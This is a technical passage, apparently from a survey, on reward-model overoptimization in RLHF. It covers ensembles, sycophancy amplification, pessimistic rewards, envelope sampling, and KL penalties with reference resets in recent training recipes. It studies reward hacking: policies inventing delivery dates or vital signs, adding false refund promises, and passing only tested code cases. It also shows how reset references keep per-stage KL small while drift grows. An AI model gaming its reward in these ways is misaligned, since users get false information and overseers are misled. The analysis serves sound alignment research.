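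Pretraining is another source of shared errors. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the policy, the proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3. If a pretrained network represents a false statement and a true one in nearly the same way, an imitator and a reward model built on it may both confuse the two, the imitator when writing and the reward model when scoring.

The replies in the comparisons usually come from the imitator, B, too. This helps with habits that B noticeably overproduces, because raters see more of them. Among the 180,000 replies in 90,000 comparisons, about 1,800 would contain a habit that B shows 1% of the time. But a behaviour that B shows in one reply per million has only a 16% chance of appearing at all. The reward model then has to extrapolate from other replies, and B's training data probably contains no human example of the behaviour.

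### What ensembles of reward models reveal

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much pretraining matters. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each group of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons.

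When one reward model picked the best of n replies, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its choices much lower than models from the same run did. Models that share a pretraining run therefore tend to overrate the same replies, and larger models had the same problem. This comparison covers only reward models, so it doesn't directly show that an imitator and a reward model share errors, but the same cause applies to both.

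Averaging the scores of several reward models helped more when their pretraining differed. For summaries of Reddit posts, the selected outputs beat the starting policy's outputs at these rates, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

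Some errors were common to every model in the ensemble of reward models. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human comparisons were in list form. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes replies far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

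The evaluator can also share these errors. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, as the judge. The 2022 curves from Gao and colleagues may likewise be too favourable, because a proxy and a gold model with similar errors would both give high scores to replies that people dislike. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real human judgments.

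### A taste for familiar text

Using more varied reward models cannot remove an error that comes from the raters. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and they find this bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that annotators tend to prefer replies to which base models assign higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters' preferences perfectly would therefore have the same bias.

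Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus τ log B(x), where τ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. The exponential tilt then becomes

P(x) proportional to B(x)^(1 + τ/λ) × exp(true reward/λ)

The reward error now depends directly on the imitator, and optimization amplifies any quirk of B that raters find familiar. If τ equals λ, optimization squares B's probabilities and then rescales them. If the imitator opens 60% of its replies with an apology, compared with 50% for the staff, the optimized policy would do so 69% of the time, assuming the rest of the reply is equally varied with or without the apology.

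This shared error makes replies more uniform, but it also suppresses rare behaviour, so it may make rare disasters less likely. Under the same assumptions, squaring the probabilities would reduce false refund promises from one reply in a thousand to about one in a million.

Training might also give a writing model and a judging model the same preferences without any new human ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They had the model from each stage of training write short stories and judge pairs of stories written by the other family. Training did make the stories more predictable, as measured by a base model from the other family. Surprisal per token fell by 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other.

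In these small models, the writer and judge did not drift together despite their shared origin. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge became more likely to choose the more predictable one by even one percentage point, according to the best estimates. The data came from only ten prompts, however, and could not exclude a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories.

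### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's mistaken belief, shows how rater bias passes into behaviour. A customer who wrongly believes that the warranty covers water damage may be happier with a reply that agrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the resulting change for the exponential tilt. If E is the set of agreeing replies, then

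P(E) − B(E) = B(E) × [1 − B(E)] × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over B's agreeing replies and m₀ is the average over the others. This is another way of writing the reward's factor in the earlier formula.

When λ is large, agreement increases if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. When λ is small, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase it even if correct replies score better on average. Shapira and colleagues also argue that a base model that is confident about the facts is nearly immune, because B(E) × [1 − B(E)] is then close to zero. This holds only if the reward gap is modest relative to λ. In the delivery-date example, the product is 0.0099, yet the rate rises by more than 34 percentage points.

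If the standard model of comparisons fits the raters, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies has the same sign as the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. This average can be negative even if a majority of raters favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time for nine pairs in ten, and 5% of the time for the tenth. The average log-odds is then −0.11, so the reward model favours correction on average.

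Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. Predicted customer satisfaction would be an example, because it is based on the customer's own opinion.

To see how common the problem is, they took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As n grew, best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. These experiments measure the reward's effect on top of B but do not compare B with people, so they don't show whether the imitator was already more sycophantic than its demonstrators.

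### When the errors cancel

The imitator and the reward model can also err in opposite directions on the same behaviour. If the imitator invents delivery dates in 1% of replies and the reward model scores those replies 1.16 points below the rest, the tilt with λ = 0.5 brings the rate back to the staff's 0.1%. But this depends on λ. The rate would be 0.32% with λ = 1 and 0.01% with λ = 0.25. If the behaviour is useful and the imitator merely overproduces it, λ = 0.25 makes it ten times too rare.

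The errors of the imitator and the reward model may cancel for some models but not for others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that imitation can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset. If raters prefer familiar text, optimizing for their preferences would partly correct an imitator that is too varied but worsen one that is not varied enough.

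A developer could try to cancel the imitator's error by adding λ log [H(x)/B(x)] to the reward, which turns the tilt of B into a tilt of H. A classifier trained on equal numbers of staff and imitator replies would estimate this log ratio, since the ideal classifier's log-odds that a reply came from the staff are log [H(x)/B(x)]. But with 10,000 replies from each source, the training data would include about 100 invented dates from the imitator and 10 from the staff, and probably no examples of a one-in-a-million behaviour.

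Shapira and colleagues propose a simpler correction. They subtract λ log (m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing replies, which is just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the base model. They prove that, among policies meeting this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL to the uncorrected optimum. Applied to invented dates, the same method would subtract 2 points and return the rate to the imitator's 1%. That is still ten times the staff's rate, and reducing it further would require knowing how far the imitator is from the staff. The correction also depends on reliably detecting the unwanted behaviour, and an optimizer may exploit the detector's mistakes.

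### Making the reward pessimistic

The pessimistic imitator described earlier gives little probability to actions it is unsure about. Reward models can be pessimistic too. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimize

average score of best-of-n replies − average score of reference replies + weight × prediction loss on the human comparisons

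At each step, training selects the best of n replies according to the current reward model and lowers that reply's score relative to the reference replies. The prediction loss prevents the model from lowering scores that the human comparisons support. A reply therefore keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

Under standard assumptions, selecting with the resulting reward does about as well as selecting with any other reward in the same class, if the comparisons cover the replies that the other reward would select. On the Reddit summarization task, the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. Its KL divergence from the dataset's distribution was large, but it still performed well, so a large divergence doesn't always mean overoptimization.

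This method addresses errors that the comparisons leave open. If the raters prefer invented delivery dates, the prediction loss preserves that preference. If a bad reply is too rare to appear among the n draws during training, nothing directly lowers its score. The method also leaves the imitator's factor B(E)/H(E) unchanged, and without a KL penalty, nothing limits how far the optimizer can move towards a remaining error.

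### Choosing which replies to label

Another approach is to collect new human labels where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues considered repeating the whole process, with fresh comparisons from the current policy after each round. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k, if these distances add up and if α and β stay the same, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts a final gain of

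d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Repetition therefore adds βd log k, although they expect the formula to fail once the steps become very small.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) addresses how to choose a small set of replies for experts to label before one final round of optimization. In the delivery-date example, eight replies from the policy optimized against the flawed reward have a 97% chance of including an invented date, because the optimizer has already made that mistake common. Eight replies from B, the obvious source to sample, have an 8% chance.

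Sampling from the optimized policy can still miss errors when there are several. The policy concentrates on the replies that the reward model overrates most, and once labels have corrected those, it may shift to other overrated replies. The proposed method, envelope sampling, therefore weights each reply by the highest probability it would get from optimizing any reward function within a chosen distance of the current one, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A developer can sample from this distribution by drawing replies from the optimized policy and randomly rejecting some, keeping improbable ones more often.

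The justification is a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. The shortfall is at most

[1/(2λ)] × coverage factor × variance of the remaining reward error among the kinds of replies labelled

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of the probability that a possible final policy gives a reply to the probability of choosing that reply for labelling. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst case of this factor. The bound assumes that the functions considered include the true reward and the corrected reward, which developers usually can't check.

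In a simple model, the choice can greatly change the number of labels needed. Suppose K bad replies have total probability ε under B, and each label corrects the reward only for the reply it describes. Envelope sampling finds them all with a number of labels proportional to K log K, and no method can do much better. Sampling from B takes about 1/ε times as many.

Dandapanthula and colleagues observed this difference in a sycophancy test. A model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed, and erred 3.1% of the time. The exact tilt with λ = 0.25 towards a judge that rewards agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers sampled from the base model, but was 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Labelling every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more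 than 14,000 from the base model.

They also tested the method on writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
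|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Optimized, labels on base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Optimized, labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The labels in this test also came from a language model, because physicians could not review thousands of notes. If its labels also favored invented vital signs, envelope sampling would find the right notes but leave the error in place. Accurate labels can correct the base model's errors as well as the judge's. In the trivia test, the final error rate was below the base model's 3.1% because the reward correctly penalized wrong answers that the base model was already giving.

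## Fixed, moving and absent reference policies in current training

The earlier bounds all need a limit on how far the optimized policy P has moved from the imitator B. Many published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 set no such limit. Some drop the KL penalty, and others measure it from a reference policy that moves with P.

### Who still penalizes distance from the imitator

Most of these recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several replies to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty from an open system for training mathematical reasoning. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from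 its starting point. *DAPO* credits five other changes with raising accuracy on a mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, and its table of gains does not list the removal of the KL penalty.

Other developers then dropped the KL penalty too. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on its reasoning model, argues that removing the penalty unlocks the model's full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and adds that it did not lead to over-optimization. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) says the penalty was removed because two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. In late 2026, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) set the penalty's weight to zero, and *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trained its specialist models without one.

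DeepSeek and NVIDIA kept a KL penalty but updated the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such intervals. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. It reports that a small penalty stabilizes training and keeps replies varied, but that the penalty can come to dominate the loss and stall learning if the reference never changes.

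Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 theory of policy optimization, list ProRL and the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models among the other systems that reset the reference. Kimi's method fits λ log(P/reference) to each reply's reward minus the average reward, which keeps P near the reference without a separate KL penalty.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a project on AI-assisted peer review, still uses a fixed reference, penalizing distance from a frozen model to prevent over-optimization. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DPO's formula also includes a reference policy.

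*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trains more than ten specialists with reinforcement learning. In the final stage, it trains a single model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists, measured on its own outputs. The reference policies are therefore the specialists rather than an imitator, and the final model is kept near them however much reinforcement learning has changed them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) follows the same general sequence.

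Even the first reference policy in a run may not imitate people closely. NVIDIA started from a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its first reference imitated a model trained with reinforcement learning.

This evidence comes from open models. *DAPO* states that the developers of leading reasoning models conceal key training details, so it is unclear how closed models compare.

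### How much the remaining penalties restrict

Suppose B produces an exploit in one reply in a million. A policy that uses the exploit in every reply is 13.8 nats from B, and the penalty is that distance times the KL coefficient.

| Training | KL coefficient | Reference | Penalty for the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | Frozen | 1.4 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | 0.014 |
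| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalls | 0.0014 |
| *DAPO*, *MiMo*, *Olmo 3* | None | None | 0 |

GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the last column is in standard deviations of reward. With R1's coefficient, the exploit is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than about 1.4% of a standard deviation, so the penalty would be weak even if the reference never moved.

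These figures may also overstate the protection. *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL* estimate the KL from sampled replies as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference's probability of a reply divided by P's. Averaged over P's replies, this equals KL(P‖B) when B is the reference. But training uses the estimate's gradient, and with the sampled replies held fixed, that gradient is

average under P of (1 − ρ) × gradient of log P(x) = −average under B of the gradient of log P(x)

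The right-hand side is the gradient of KL(B‖P) rather than KL(P‖B). Minimizing KL(B‖P) trains P to imitate B by log loss, which gives almost no weight to behaviour that B almost never shows. The earlier policy that causes a disaster in 13% of its replies, compared with one in a million under B, has a KL(P‖B) of 1.40 nats. Its KL(B‖P) is 0.14 nats, and making the disaster rarer under B would not raise it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes the gradient unbiased by multiplying the estimator by the ratio of the current policy to the one that wrote the replies.

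Recipes without a KL penalty usually keep clipping, which limits the size of each update. *DAPO* removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 28% above its value under the policy that generated the current batch. That policy is updated between batches, so the increases can compound. At 28% per batch, a token with a probability of one in a million could become nearly certain after 56 batches.

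### How resets change the guarantee

Suppose training solves every stage exactly, with the same reward r and coefficient λ. The first stage starts from B and ends at the exponential tilt:

P₁(x) proportional to B(x) exp(r(x)/λ)

P₁ then becomes the reference, and the second stage tilts it again:

P₂(x) proportional to P₁(x) exp(r(x)/λ), and therefore to B(x) exp(2r(x)/λ)

After k stages,

P_k(x) proportional to B(x) exp(r(x)/(λ/k))

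which is the optimum of a single stage with B as the reference and a coefficient of λ/k. If the coefficient varies, the values of 1/λ add up. By this rule, 26 fully solved stages at 0.001 would equal one stage at about 0.00004.

The table uses the earlier example of an assistant whose replies are 90% routine, 9.9% unusually helpful and 0.1% false refund promises, with predicted satisfaction of 5, 8 and 10. Each stage uses λ = 5.

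| Stages | Equivalent single λ | False promises | KL from the previous stage | KL from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.033 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.047 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 35% | 0.022 | 3.17 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 97% | 0.003 | 6.62 |

Each of the twenty stages moves the policy by less than 0.05 nats, and together the moves add up to less than half a nat. The final policy is still 6.62 nats from B, which is possible because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A developer who monitors only the KL from the current reference will see small values at every stage.

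With more stages, the KL from B approaches −log of the probability that B gives to the highest-scoring replies. This value is 6.9 nats in this example, but it would be about 690 nats if B gave the highest-scoring reply a probability of 10^(−300). The coefficient λ does not itself limit the total KL from B. A developer could limit it by keeping a copy of the original B, measuring KL(P‖B), and stopping when it reaches a set budget.

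Real stages also end before they reach the optimum, and the policy can pick up habits by chance along the way. With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps pulling the policy back from these habits. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes the habits part of the reference, so the penalty then discourages removing them. If a habit that the reward doesn't score began in one in a million replies, and its odds grew by 70% in each of 26 stages, it would end up in about half of all replies.

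### Coverage collapse and the case for resets

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resetting the reference anyway. They measure coverage by the average number of draws a policy needs to produce one of the best replies. Ordinary policy-gradient training can make this number very large while the average reward rises.

For example, a policy might give the best reply (reward 1) 10% of the time, a nearly-as-good reply (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a worthless reply (reward 0) 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.73. For a simple softmax policy, the gradient changes each reply's logit (the number that sets its probability) in proportion to the reply's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That product is 0.027 for the best reply and 0.119 for the second best, so a small step raises the average reward but makes the best reply rarer. Adding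 a KL penalty doesn't alter the first step, because the penalty's gradient is zero where P equals B.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the effect is extreme. The base model gives the best reply at least one time in six, so best-of-26 with an accurate reward would find it 99% of the time. Policy-gradient training first drives the best reply's probability almost to zero, and the gradient towards it then nearly vanishes. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This growth occurs even with exact gradients and with any penalty towards the fixed base model, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy come within ε of the optimum is too weak to prevent the early drop in the best reply's probability.

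Resets avoid this by allowing a strong penalty within each stage. Each stage moves the policy only a short way from the latest reference, where learning is easy, and these moves accumulate. If the base model needs C draws on average to produce a best reply, k stages bring the policy within λ log(2C)/k of the best reward, provided each stage ends close enough to its optimum. For most prompts, every intermediate policy gives the best replies at least half as often as the base model does. On the problem above, a simplified PPO with resets needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε³.

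With C = 6, λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the proof requires 249 stages, each ending within about six billionths of a nat of its target. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch. Their complete guarantees also cover only policies that are simple functions of fixed features, and they treat each reply as a single choice. The theory gives good reason to think resets can help, but it doesn't establish that the DeepSeek or Kimi runs would have collapsed without them.

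It does expose a conflict with the safety argument, because the same 249 stages are equivalent to one stage with a λ of 0.004, which leaves almost no anchor to B. That freedom lets the policy reach the best replies when the reward is accurate, but it also lets the policy find false promises efficiently when the reward model ranks them highest. Moving far from B is sometimes part of the aim. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that making models copy human thought prevents them from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

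### Do verifiable rewards need less anchoring?

Developers who weaken or drop the penalty often use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking, for example, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *DAPO* and *DeepSeek-R1* both use such rewards to avoid the reward hacking that learned reward models are prone to. The argument is that the policy has less need to stay close to the reference policy if the reward has no errors to exploit.

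If the reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, an exact optimizer makes no reply more than 1/B(correct) times as likely as it is under B, however small λ is and however many resets there are. In the limit, P is B restricted to correct replies, which is a quantilizer with q equal to B's success rate. R1-Zero began with an average accuracy of 15.6% on its mathematics benchmark. On a problem with that success rate, the density ratio is at most 6.4, so a behavior that the check does not detect and that has a one-in-a-million chance under B rises to at most about one in 156,000. The bound is much weaker on problems that B almost never solves.

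Trained policies do not stay this close to B, though. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, including one that adds a false refund promise to each answer. Shenfeld found that reinforcement learning tends towards nearby solutions, which is somewhat reassuring but does not provide a bound. In early runs of *DAPO*, the sampled replies to some prompts became nearly identical, whereas B restricted to correct replies would have kept B's variety among them. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language to R1's training, even though it slightly lowered performance. NVIDIA's model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, despite verifiable rewards and a small KL penalty. These faults were easy to see, and the developers could write a new reward or penalty for each, but a rare habit that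 looks normal would be harder to catch.

Checkable rewards can be wrong too. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, the training check for mathematics compares answers as strings, so it can reject a correct answer written in a different form. *Scaling Up RL* rewards code by the fraction of tests it passes, so a program that handles only the tested cases would get the full reward.

The argument also doesn't extend to tasks that no program can check. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a language model that scores replies against written criteria. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy judges its own replies on hard-to-verify tasks, and reinforcement learning trains its writing and judging jointly, using few human annotations. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes scoring highly robust. But when the writer and the judge are the same network, they are especially likely to share errors.

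*DeepSeek-R1* deals with this risk by limiting how long the model trains on preference-based rewards, instead of how far it moves from a reference policy. Its second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that stopping early had the same effect as a KL penalty in their experiments, so this may work well in practice. But limiting training time gives no upper bound on how often the model does something that people almost never do.
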